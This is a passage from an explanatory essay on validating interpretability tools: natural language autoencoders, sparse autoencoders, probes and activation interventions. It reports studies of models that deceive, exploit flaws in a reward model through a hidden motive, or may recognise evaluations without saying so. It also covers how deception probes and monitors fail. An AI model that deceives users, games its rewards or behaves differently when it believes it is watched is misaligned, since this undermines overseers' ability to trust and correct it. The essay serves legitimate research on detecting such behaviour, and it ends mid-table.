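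When Huang and colleagues varied size and *k* separately, size hardly mattered. Raising *k* from 32 to 128 cut the rare features' rate from 64.5% to 49.7%, because a higher *k* puts the cut-off where many features have nearly equal scores and a small change in wording can reorder them. Reconstruction improved over the same range, so a researcher who looked only at that score would have chosen the less reliable SAE. Adding a training objective that keeps active features ranked above the closest inactive ones recovered 8.83 percentage points. Some of the remaining losses may be legitimate, since a feature that responds to a particular word should switch off when a paraphrase removes that word.

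### Labels written as sentences

An SAE feature has one name, which researchers can test on thousands of passages. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) generates a new description for every activation, so each description is in effect a label for that activation alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and described it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

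An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes an activation and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor sees only this text and produces an activation from it. Training rewards the verbalizer for text that leads to a close reconstruction, and meanwhile the reconstructor learns to read what the verbalizer writes. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

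FVE = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the activations)

Predicting the average activation every time would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The Claude NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective does not require the text to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score rose. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes what a language model might be "thinking" at the end of each one, and the verbalizer learns to produce such summaries from the activations. The NLA therefore begins by imitating another model's guesses. The warm start alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

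### Invented details

The text that NLAs produce often contains false claims. To measure how often, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller model extract each claim about the text and check it. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, reports that 64% of their claims about themes were supported, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. The false claims were usually on topic. For example, the NLA's output for a passage about Korean historical records included a source that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers read NLA text for repeated themes.

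These figures cover only claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. An NLA's claim that the model suspects a test cannot be checked this way, and the error rate for checkable claims is at best a rough guide to how often such claims are wrong.

Good reconstruction does not show that a description is accurate either. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an NLA for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B whose warm start used deliberately false summaries. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal NLA, but a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one. The normal NLA had started at 21%, so its claims became less accurate as its reconstructions improved. On the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Reconstruction may depend mostly on a few true fragments, particularly the final word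 of the passage, which even the false summaries usually quoted correctly.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction shows only that a text is sufficient to identify an activation. A library shelf mark similarly identifies a book without describing its contents. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested claims by changing them one at a time. The reconstruction detectably depended on about 2% of 1,517 specific claims from a released natural language autoencoder. The true share is probably higher, because a control test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

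To be useful in practice, the text should let a reader tell a true account from a false one. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this by having a language model pick the true account of a conversation from a set of near-misses. On a scale where 0% is the result with shuffled evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking, the language model scored 12% using NLA text for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% using NLA text for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 92–100% using the transcript itself.

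That comparison favours the transcript because the transcript settles the answer. In another of Denamganaï's tests, the transcript did not settle whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activations, but the NLA text never mentioned the hint. An NLA can therefore omit information that is present in the activations.

Changing the training helps somewhat. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final phase that rewards true claims and penalises false ones, which made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they applied this reward throughout training, the text became vague and heavily hedged. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, instead trained a natural language autoencoder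 to model the whole range of activations compatible with a text, which curbed the growth of invented claims.

### Checking reports of unspoken suspicion

The best-known use of NLAs is to detect evaluation awareness that a model does not put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response by Claude Opus 4.6 and counted the transcript as "aware" if a grader found a reference to testing in the NLA explanation of any of them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports awareness on 26% of SWE-bench Verified coding problems, in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

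Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved when the belief ought to:

- **Tests against real use.** The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test. Among 50 internal coding transcripts it flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
- **Steering.** The researchers computed a direction from the difference between a prompt that announces a test and a matched prompt that does not. Adding it raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
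- **Realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. The measure fell or stayed level on all of them, although several of the differences were within noise.

Random invention could not easily produce this pattern. The evidence that "awareness" is the right word is weaker. An NLA that only described test-like text would also pass the first and third checks. In the steering check, the verbalizer may have just read back the direction the researchers added.

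Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the measure moves in the right direction, so a result of 26% does not mean that the model believed it was in a test 26% of the time. The any-of-50 rule magnifies small errors. If a grader wrongly flagged one in a thousand explanations, with independent errors, the rule would flag about 5% of transcripts. The measure can also be too low, as in a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, where it showed less awareness than the model openly expressed.

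The same team had firmer confirmation in another case. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA text described the user as a native speaker of that language well before the switch, so the researchers suspected faulty training data. They then found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated replies.

### Results in auditing tests

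Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The model exploited supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. Anthropic reports that AI auditors without access to the training data uncovered this motive 12–15% of the time when they had an NLA and less than 3% of the time when they didn't, even if they had other interpretability tools.

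This is an improvement, but auditors with an NLA still failed at least 85% of the time, and they did not find significantly more odd behaviours than auditors without one. The results also depended on the layer, since NLAs trained on a later layer produced text about individual quirks but not the motive behind them.

In further tests, Bazzani and Mossing asked the small model Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. For almost every phrasing of the question, it answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the original text, so the descriptions contained information that the model did not otherwise report. Scores for the period of a book rose early in training and later fell, even though reconstruction kept improving.

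A tool with this record is better suited to suggesting what to investigate than to supplying evidence for a release report.

### What a paper should report

A paper that names features should at least show random examples from the whole range of activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is a good precedent. It bases each feature's description on up to ten of the feature's strongest examples and five from each quarter of its nonzero activations.

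The scoring should use text that was not used to write the description. The same paper tests each description on separate articles, with up to 50 active examples and 50 random inactive ones. It also includes up to 50 harder cases, in which the feature is inactive but another with a similar direction is active. These cases can show whether a "coffee" feature responds to hot drinks in general. Two language models write descriptions, and each tests the other's.

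Even this procedure is a weak test of recall, because few of the random inactive passages will contain the named thing. Researchers should also collect examples of the named thing independently of the feature, including paraphrases and common subtypes, and count how often the feature fires on them.

The paper should include the passages where the name fails, whether the feature activates without the named thing or doesn't activate when the named thing is present. A reader who sees "coffin" in these passages can correct the name without repeating the study.

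A paper should also state how many features the researchers examined and what share they could not name. Thirty convincing names are stronger evidence if the researchers examined forty features than if they searched 16,000. Ronge and colleagues found many features for which they had no meaningful interpretation. For an NLA, the equivalent figures are how many activations the researchers read, how many descriptions mentioned the reported theme, and what share of the checkable claims were false.

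## Whether a score tracks the named property or something correlated with it

A score can look like a perfect measure of one property when it actually tracks another that always accompanies it. In the invented team's transcripts, deception always comes with an instruction to mislead. That instruction is a nuisance attribute, a property that differs from the named one but may be correlated with it. Psychologists worked on this problem in the 1950s, when they needed to know whether a questionnaire measured anxiety or something else that anxious people have in common.

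### Construct validity

A multiple-choice spelling test is easy to check by giving the same pupils dictation. An anxiety test has no comparable check, because every available measure of anxiety is itself open to doubt. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to validate a test in such cases. Construct validity is the extent to which the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the property it is named after.

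In Cronbach and Meehl's example, scores on a test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for predicting sweating, but not for claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would sweat too. Cronbach and Meehl then imagine further results that favor anxiety over ambition. Test X also correlates with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is (0.45) and with how badly electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking (0.55). It has almost no correlation with social class, vocational aims or values, although a measure of ambition should.

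*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) distinguishes two kinds of evidence that a score measures the named property. Convergent evidence is agreement between different ways of measuring the same property. Discriminant evidence shows that the score does not track other properties from which it should differ. The paper cites a test of "social intelligence" that lacked discriminant evidence and so gave no sign that social intelligence was a separate ability. The test's memory, comprehension and vocabulary parts correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with each other, but 0.31 to 0.48 with the matching parts of a general test of mental alertness.

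Campbell and Fiske also point out that every test combines a trait with a method, and that either can account for the score. Agreement between two nearly identical methods shows only that a measurement is reliable. The invented team's held-out transcripts come from the same kinds of prompt as its training transcripts, so testing on them mostly measures reliability.

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) trained probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight language models and asked each model to rate the same four states from 0 to 9. Each rating should track its own probe more closely than the other three. It did so in only 9 of 32 cases, when picking probes at random would give 8, though a finer comparison found a slight preference for the right probe. Asking for a rating also shifted the probe scores by about three standard deviations, as did asking about the length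 of the previous reply.

Martorell and Bianchi blame the ratings, because the probes had passed two other tests. Steering along a probe's direction changed the model's replies as expected, and when the model was told to sound happy, for example, its replies scored higher on the happiness probe. Both tests are convergent, so a probe for interest that also responded to happiness could pass them.

### Equal accuracy, different scores

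High accuracy on held-out data doesn't provide discriminant evidence either. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, demonstrates this with two imaginary scores. Let *T* be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and let *N* be the same for the food. The scores are

*s*₁ = *T*

*s*₂ = *T* + *αN*, with *α* between 0 and 1

If *α* is 0.7, the four possible reviews score as follows:

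| Service | Food | *s*₁ | *s*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 1 | 1.7 |
| Good | Bad | 1 | 1 |
| Bad | Good | 0 | 0.7 |
| Bad | Bad | 0 | 0 |

Both scores rank every review that praises the service above every review that criticises it, so both have an AUROC of 1. But rewriting only the comments about the food changes *s*₂ by 0.7 and leaves *s*₁ unchanged.

Klein tested real probes this way. The measure is the average change in the score when an edit changes only the nuisance, divided by the gap between the average scores of the two target classes. A result of 0 means no net shift, and 1 means changing the nuisance moves the score as much as changing the named property would. For *s*₂ the result is *α*, provided that good food and good service are unrelated in the reviews used to compute the gap.

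For each of four settings, Klein trained 70 ordinary linear probes on each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In the training data, the named property and the nuisance went together in 90% of texts. The table gives the shifts for the probes whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to that of the best one.

| Named property | Nuisance | Edit | Shift, Qwen | Shift, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
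| Opinion of the service in restaurant reviews | Opinion of the food | People rewrote the comments on food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse, in biographies | Gender | Swapped pronouns, gendered nouns and first name | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative opinion in Amazon reviews | First-person wording | "Would recommend" became "I would recommend" | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative opinion in Amazon reviews | Negation | "Doesn't work" became "fails" | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

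For some of the most accurate "service" probes, changing the opinion of the food moved the score most of the way from one service class to the other. These probes also responded fully to edits that changed the opinion of the service, so a convergent test would not have revealed their sensitivity to opinions about food.

Any edit changes the activations a little, so Klein used placebo edits to estimate how much of a score shift comes from editing itself. These edits replace neutral words with synonyms and change neither property. They moved the scores by a median of only 0.01 to 0.06. The placebo is less informative for the restaurant reviews, because people rewrote much more of that text than a synonym swap would.

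In the two Amazon settings, the training data tied each nuisance, negation or first-person wording, to negative opinion equally strongly. Typical probes picked up first-person wording more (0.12–0.17, against 0.05–0.06 for negation), even though in ordinary reviews negation is about twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones and first-person wording is equally common in both. A researcher's sense of which properties naturally belong together is therefore a poor guide to what a probe has learned.

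When the property and the nuisance were unrelated in the training data, the average shift fell to within 0.08 of zero in every setting except the restaurant reviews, where it was 0.02 to 0.28 on Qwen. Scores for individual restaurant reviews still shifted by a median of 0.25, some up and some down. This is probably because the model represents opinions about food and service similarly, since the directions for the two had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83.

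Better training data for a probe can't fully separate two properties that the model itself confuses. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, asked models whether syllogisms were logically valid. Qwen2.5-32B labelled every valid syllogism with a true-sounding conclusion as valid, but only 61% of those with a false-sounding one. The directions for "valid" and "plausible" were also similar, with an average cosine of 0.53 to 0.64 across two models and two ways of prompting. A "validity" score that moved with plausibility would then accurately reflect the model's judgement but would still be a poor measure of validity. A researcher can distinguish this case from a badly trained probe by checking whether the model's answers change along with the score.

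Researchers usually pick the probe with the highest accuracy on development data. Klein also tried picking the one that did best on texts where the property and the nuisance disagree, such as reviews with good service and bad food. On Qwen, this cut the shift from 0.69 to 0.54 for the restaurant reviews and from 0.22 to 0.13 for the biographies. Adding probes with the nuisance direction removed cut it further, to 0.34 and 0.03, with a loss in AUROC below 0.01. The method needs labels for the nuisance but no edited texts. It can't detect a score that simply reverses the nuisance, because such a score would also do perfectly on the texts used for selection.

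The study's main weakness is its edits. Two language models screened them and rejected many, including 59% of the restaurant edits. Two other models still classified 12% to 22% of a sample of accepted negation edits as wrong, usually because the edit had changed the strength of the opinion. Klein moved another setting, on toxic comments about religious and sexual minorities, to an appendix because swapping the group often changed what the comment claimed. Klein also studied only linear probes on two fairly small models, with one nuisance at a time.

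### When two labels coincide

In Klein's data, one text in ten broke the link between the property and the nuisance. If no text breaks it, the two are perfectly correlated, and nothing in a probe's training data distinguishes them. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied this case with a game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, for example "The access flag is currently set to 1." A user then introduces themselves as an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

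Suppose a researcher trains a "truth probe" only on conversations with allies, where the model is honest:

1. With allies, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are always the same.
2. A probe trained to predict the true bit therefore gets exactly the same data as a probe trained to predict the prescribed answer. They are one probe with two possible names.
3. With rivals, the two are always opposites. If the probe has an AUROC of *a* for the true bit, it must have 1 − *a* for the prescribed answer.
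4. An AUROC near 0 for truth is thus also an AUROC near 1 for the prescribed answer. It does not show that the model has lost or hidden the truth.

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for lying to rivals until it did so in every test conversation. At the last layer, the probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for predicting the true bit in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. A researcher who had only the first figure might have reported that the model had learned to conceal what it knew. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison isn't perfectly fair, but it shows that the bit was still readable.

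When two properties are aliased, a probe may follow either one. In two other models, which learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, the ally-trained probes did track the truth, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

Retraining a probe for every condition can mislead in a similar way. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded system prompts and tested probes on conversations with rivals. A single probe, trained once on another prompt and then frozen, had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 across all 14. New probes, each trained on one prompt's ally conversations only, ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which could be mistaken for evidence that the wording had inverted the model's representation of truth. For one prompt, both the retrained and the frozen probe were perfect on new ally conversations, but with rivals the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986.

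Jayabahu makes five recommendations:

- Train truth probes on both honest and deceptive contexts wherever labelled examples of deception exist.
- When comparing prompts or models, report the scores of one frozen probe next to those of retrained ones.
- Vary the output symbol independently of the answer. In the main experiments the model replied with one of two letters, whose meanings changed every time, so a probe could not succeed by predicting the letter.
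- Report how often the model lies separately for each true answer, and compare ways of inducing deception only on models that behave alike.
- Choose token positions with each model's chat format in mind, and report the uncertainty of every score.

The first recommendation is the hardest to follow, because a company monitoring a model it has never caught lying has no labelled lies. The game is also far from ordinary deception, since the model answers with a single token and the prompt states the bit. The successful probe may therefore just read a retained copy of the bit. Jayabahu built a version in which the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe could read the inferred bit only from deeper layers, which suggests that it was not reading a copy from the prompt, but none of the models lied reliably in that version.

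Published lie detectors show signs of the same confusion on more natural data. Von Klinski and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B questions such as "What is 7+6?" and told it to put the answer in square brackets. They compared "(13)", which is true but disobeys the instruction, with "[11]", which is false but obeys it. All but one of the earlier probes had an AUROC below 0.4 for truth, and most were below 0.2, apparently because they had learned to treat obedience as a sign of truth. The exception did well here but ranked true and false answers backwards in another of the paper's tests. A probe trained with additional examples, in which the system prompt tells the model to give a false answer and each answer is labelled by whether it is true, had an AUROC of 1.000.

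### The wording of the prompt

An "evaluation awareness" direction is also usually a difference of averages, between prompts that announce a test and prompts that look like ordinary use, and researchers have to choose the wording of both. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much that choice matters. Noël wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to suggest ordinary use, then wrapped each of the 36 possible pairs around identical task text.

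The score, also used in earlier studies, was the largest distance from an AUROC of 0.5 at any layer. On four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, its correlation with the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the wording of the prompts. The correlation was positive for 21 prompt pairs and negative for 15. Noël got +0.94, −0.02 or −0.82 with the same announcement of a test by changing only the prompt that suggested ordinary use. Two published studies had disagreed about whether the score rises or falls with model size, and both results lie within the full range of −0.99 to +0.94.

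The directions also differed with the wording. Two directions built from different tasks with the same wording were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while two built with different wordings had a cosine similarity of about 0.37.

Only 0.8% of the variation in the scores came from differences between the models. Much more came from the fact that different wordings rank the models differently. To work out what would help, Noël used a formula from psychological measurement for the reliability of a comparison between models, given *k* wordings and *n* sets of test items:

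reliability = *σ*²(model) / [*σ*²(model) + *σ*²(model × wording)/*k* + *σ*²(model × items)/*n* + *σ*²(residual)/*kn*]

Each *σ*² is a variance, and the conventional minimum for the result is 0.80. One wording and one set of items gave 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise this only to 0.021, because the model-by-wording term would not shrink, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. If the models really differ as much as published scores suggest, about nine wordings would be enough to reach 0.80.

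The "test" items were mostly multiple-choice questions and the others were real user requests, so a simple classifier that counted words separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks by scrambling the labels that define the direction. Directions built from the scrambled labels still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores for the four Qwen models.

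These figures come from a small set of models. When Noël repeated the experiment on two other model families, the correlation was again sometimes positive and sometimes negative, but the exact variances differed. The study leaves open whether models represent being tested at all, but it does undermine using a single pair of prompts to compare models.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that the choice of system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in the performance of deception probes, while the training data explained 2.5%. The paper takes this as a sign that the probes detect the intent to deceive, since different prompts describe different intents. But a probe that detected only the wording of its instruction would depend on the prompt just as much, so this result doesn't show whether the probes detect intent or wording.

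### Minimal pairs for the deception signature

The hypothetical team can test these rival interpretations with minimal pairs, which are two texts that differ in one property and are otherwise identical. Suppose the sales agent that invents a delivery date is told in its system prompt that a customer's sofa will arrive on Friday. The assistant is honest with the customer in every pair below, so the score of a genuine deception signature should barely change.

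| Nuisance | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | "Friday", about a sofa | "Friday", about a sale of shares |
| Instruction to mislead | "Friday", after a neutral system prompt | "Friday", after a system prompt that orders the assistant to say Tuesday |
| Disobedience | "[Friday]", after a request for square brackets | "(Friday)", after the same request |
| Falsehood | The customer asks the assistant to recite "The sofa comes on Friday", and it does | The same, with "Tuesday" |
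| Unlikely answer | "Friday", after several examples with correct dates | "Friday", after several examples with wrong dates |
| Tone | "Friday", in plain words | "Friday", in the voice of a film villain |
| Length | "It will arrive on Friday." | The same sentence after two more about how deliveries work |

The pairs on disobedience and unlikely answers adapt tests by von Klinski and colleagues, and the recital adapts one by Gupta and colleagues. The team should also run the edits on deceptive answers, because a nuisance may affect only those.

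The table needs a counterpart in which only deception changes. A customer who wants to know the date gets "Friday" in one version and "Tuesday" in the other, and the score should differ between them. This pair alone would be weak evidence, since a direction that responded to any mismatch with the system prompt would also pass. However, such a direction would respond to the recital of "Tuesday" as well. Finally, the team needs placebo edits, such as changing "sofa" to "couch".

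Suppose honest answers score 2 on average and deceptive ones 6, a gap of 4. If adding an instruction to say "Tuesday" raises the score of an honest "Friday" answer by 3, the shift is 0.75 of the gap. If the placebo shift is 0.05, the team would have to conclude that its signature responds mostly to the instruction. Noël's results suggest repeating each pair in about ten wordings and averaging the absolute changes as well as the signed ones, because opposite shifts cancel out in a signed average.

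Some of these pairs differ in more than one way. An assistant that says "Friday" after an order to say "Tuesday" is also disobeying, so the pair on instructions changes two things, and the team needs the pair on square brackets to tell them apart. The team also has to write most of the answers itself. A model's activations may differ between a lie someone else wrote for it and a lie it produced itself, which is a good reason to add the model's own lies wherever the team can find them.

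### Does the list of nuisances ever end?

No finite set of pairs can rule out every nuisance that a signature might respond to, and von Klinski and colleagues found a case where a good set was not enough. On Google's Gemma 4, a probe that asks the model "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three of their tests for stand-ins for truth. But its AUROC was only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same persona prompt, so it was probably tracking something that nobody had thought to test. Klein therefore calls such tests necessary evidence but does not say that they establish construct validity.

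The label itself suggests which nuisances to test first, which weakens the objection. Campbell and Fiske observe that anyone who proposes a new construct already has in mind how it differs from existing ones. A team that chooses the label "deception" over "falsehood" or "obedience" has already identified those two as nuisances. The list also need not be endless. In their checklist, Gupta and colleagues ask for two to five rival explanations, written down in advance.

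The training data may point to other correlated properties. Noël's word-counting classifier showed which words distinguished the "test" items, among them "choice" and "choices". The invented team could run the same analysis on its 400 transcripts in a few minutes, and would probably find "shares" and "mislead" among the most predictive words.

Testing many nuisance variables is also easier with models than with people. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) points out that psychologists struggle to test the same participants on many constructs, while a researcher can easily give the same language model another task. A single design can also control for several nuisance variables at once. If true and false answers follow the same prompt, the prompt's topic, instruction and length are the same for both.

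How much the list should cover depends on where the team will use the score. A team that will monitor only a furniture shop's assistant can reasonably leave out fiction and medieval peasants. If it later wants to use the same score on a general-purpose chatbot, whose users write a lot of fiction, it will first have to build the pairs it left out.

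## What interventions show about a labelled component

To test whether a model uses what a deception score measures, a researcher has to change the activations and see what happens to the output. Minimal pairs can show that the score follows deception and not the topic or the system prompt, but they can't test for use because they only involve reading activations.

### Necessity, sufficiency, specificity and role

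An intervention can support four different claims about a component, which may be a direction, a feature or a part of a layer.

| Claim | Experiment | Supporting result for the deception signature |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Ablate the direction where the model normally lies | The model lies less |
| Sufficiency | Add the direction where the model is normally honest | The model starts to lie |
| Specificity | Make the same edits during unrelated tasks | Arithmetic and translation hardly change |
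| Role | Find a case where "deception" and a rival name predict different results | The result matches "deception" |

Researchers use "necessary" and "sufficient" more loosely here than in logic. If ablating the direction cuts the rate of lying from 80% to 30%, they would usually call the direction necessary, although the model can still lie without it.

Some of these claims can be true of a component while others are false. For example, a component that helps the model write grammatical sentences is necessary for lying, because the model can't deceive anyone with incoherent text, but it isn't specific to lying. Adding a direction may also make a model lie when it would otherwise be honest, even though its ordinary lies have a different cause.

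### What each rung of the causal ladder supports

Joshi and colleagues apply a causal ladder with three rungs to interpretability: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. In their example, *h* is an activation and *y* is whether the model refuses a request.

On the first rung, *p*(*y* | *h*) differs from *p*(*y*), so knowing the activation helps predict refusal. A barometer meets this standard because its reading helps predict storms. The second rung concerns *p*(*y* | do(*h* := *h̃*)), where "do" means that the researcher sets the activation to *h̃* instead of waiting for a prompt that produces it. The barometer fails this standard because turning its needle by hand doesn't cause a storm.

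If setting the activation changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can claim that intervening at this point changes refusal under the tested conditions. According to Joshi and colleagues, this result does not establish that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal).

The third rung concerns a single case. Suppose a jailbreak worked on one prompt, and a researcher asks what change to the activations would have made the model refuse. A correct answer holds for that run. To extend it to other prompts, the researcher needs a model of how the network's parts affect each other.

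An intervention can also mislead researchers about what a component does. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing a certain song region of the bird's brain disrupts its singing at once, but permanently destroying the region impairs singing only temporarily. They explain that sudden silencing also disrupts the circuits downstream, so its effect doesn't isolate what the region itself does.

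Ablating a component of a neural network can make it seem more important than it is, because the rest of the network hasn't been trained to work without it. Ablation can also make a component seem less important than it is. After researchers ablate an attention head, a part of a layer that moves information between tokens, later components sometimes make up for some of the loss. The amount varies between inputs, so a small effect doesn't prove that the head was unimportant.

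Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers test competing labels by predicting where and when an edit will have an effect and what it will leave unchanged. For example, the sales assistant says "Tuesday" although it has the correct delivery date for the sofa, Friday. If the team's direction represents deception, ablating it should make the assistant say "Friday". If the direction represents the assistant's information about the delivery date, ablating it should produce a vague answer or a random day. The assistant would stop lying in both cases, so the team needs to record what it says instead.

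### Moving a computation to another prompt

If a component carries a computation such as addition, it should be possible to move that computation into a different prompt. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this on attention heads in three models with 7–8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The models answered simple questions of five kinds: arithmetic, comparisons between items, properties of numbers, dates and clock times. The heads faced four tests:

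1. **Necessity.** Quirke set a head's output to zero at every token and measured how much less likely the correct answer became. A head counted as selective if this hurt one kind of question more than any other.
2. **Decodability.** A simple classifier tried to predict the kind of question from the activations of the selected heads. Its accuracy was between 0.76 and 0.93.
3. **Same-prompt repair.** After ablating a head, Quirke restored its original activation, either only at the tokens of the prompt or only at those of the answer.
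4. **Cross-prompt transfer.** Quirke copied a head's activation from a source prompt, for example one that asks for addition, into a matched target prompt that asks for subtraction. If the head carries addition, the model should now add.

The fourth test needs controls because inserting activations from another prompt can change the output for many reasons. In the same-computation control, the source and target prompts ask for the same operation in different surface forms, so any effect must come from something other than a change of operation. In the same-answer control, the two prompts ask for different operations but have the same answer. Quirke also inserted random activations of matched size, and patched prompts with their own activations to check that the procedure itself did not disrupt the model.

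The results for clock-time questions in Qwen show why the controls matter. Removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats (natural-log units), making that answer about 6.5 times less likely. The largest drop for any other kind of question was 0.486 nats, a factor of about 1.6. For the leading head of the five, restoring the activation at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage, compared with 6% at the answer's tokens.

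Quirke's intervention does not suggest that the head carries anything specific to addition, although the preceding evidence might well lead a researcher to name it "time addition". When Quirke moved the head's activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.209, but the same-computation control raised it by 1.338. Impossible answers and formatting distractors also became more likely, so the head had carried over something broad about the source prompt.

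Quirke reports transfer results for eight representative heads or sets of heads that had passed the first three tests. All eight failed the fourth, and some had almost no effect. One Mistral head for dates fully repaired the damage in its own prompt but raised the source answer's log-probability by only 0.001 in another prompt.

A negative result like this is informative only if the method can detect a computation that does transfer. Quirke therefore ran two positive controls:

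- **A function vector in Qwen.** A function vector is a direction, computed from worked examples, that makes a model perform a task. Adding one to a prompt that didn't specify the task raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, success stayed at zero.
- **A toy network.** Quirke trained a small network three times to add and subtract. In one of the three runs, the network stored the choice of operation compactly enough to move. Transferring it raised the rate of switched answers from 0.04 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the strongest random control.

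Neither control involved an attention head in a full-sized model overriding an explicit instruction, which is what the main experiment tested. Only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type went through the full transfer test, and the main transfer results lack a complete set of confidence intervals. Quirke therefore does not claim that no transferable state exists. Such a state could be spread over several components or sit outside the attention heads.

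The test is demanding, and a head that fails it may still be essential in its own prompt. But the failure leaves a name like "addition" unsupported, because that name implies the same content wherever the head is active. The invented team could run a similar test by taking activations from a conversation in which the assistant lies about a sofa and inserting them into an honest conversation about a bookcase. The control would use activations from an honest conversation about the sofa. If the assistant starts giving false dates equally often in both cases, the team has shown an effect of inserting activations from a sofa conversation, but has no evidence that it transferred deception.

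### An edit that creates its own effect

An edit to a direction can change a model's behaviour in exactly the expected way even if the model never uses that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that has three internal units and simply outputs its input *x*:

- The first unit copies *x*, but nothing later in the network reads it.
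- The second unit is always 0. The output would include twice its value if it were ever active.
- The third unit copies *x* and passes it to the output.

The internal activation is therefore (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is 2 × 0 + *x* = *x*. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in the value from a run on 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

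In an ordinary run, the input reaches the output only through the third unit. But patching this direction makes the network behave as if its input had been 5, so the researcher may mistakenly conclude that the direction carries the input. The first unit differed between the two runs, and the patch used that difference to activate the second unit, which had been dormant.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The model completed sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. In a typical sentence, Mary and John visit a shop, John hands over some milk, and GPT-2 has to name the recipient. To find the answer, "Mary", it uses information about which name came first. The researchers searched two places for a direction that carries this information. The first was an MLP layer, which processes each token separately. Earlier work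 had found that this layer contributes little to the task. The second was the residual stream, the running total to which every part of the network adds its output.

They then patched in activations from a sentence with the names in the other order and measured the percentage by which GPT-2's preference for the correct name fell. A drop of more than 100% means that GPT-2 prefers the wrong name on average.

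| Edit | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
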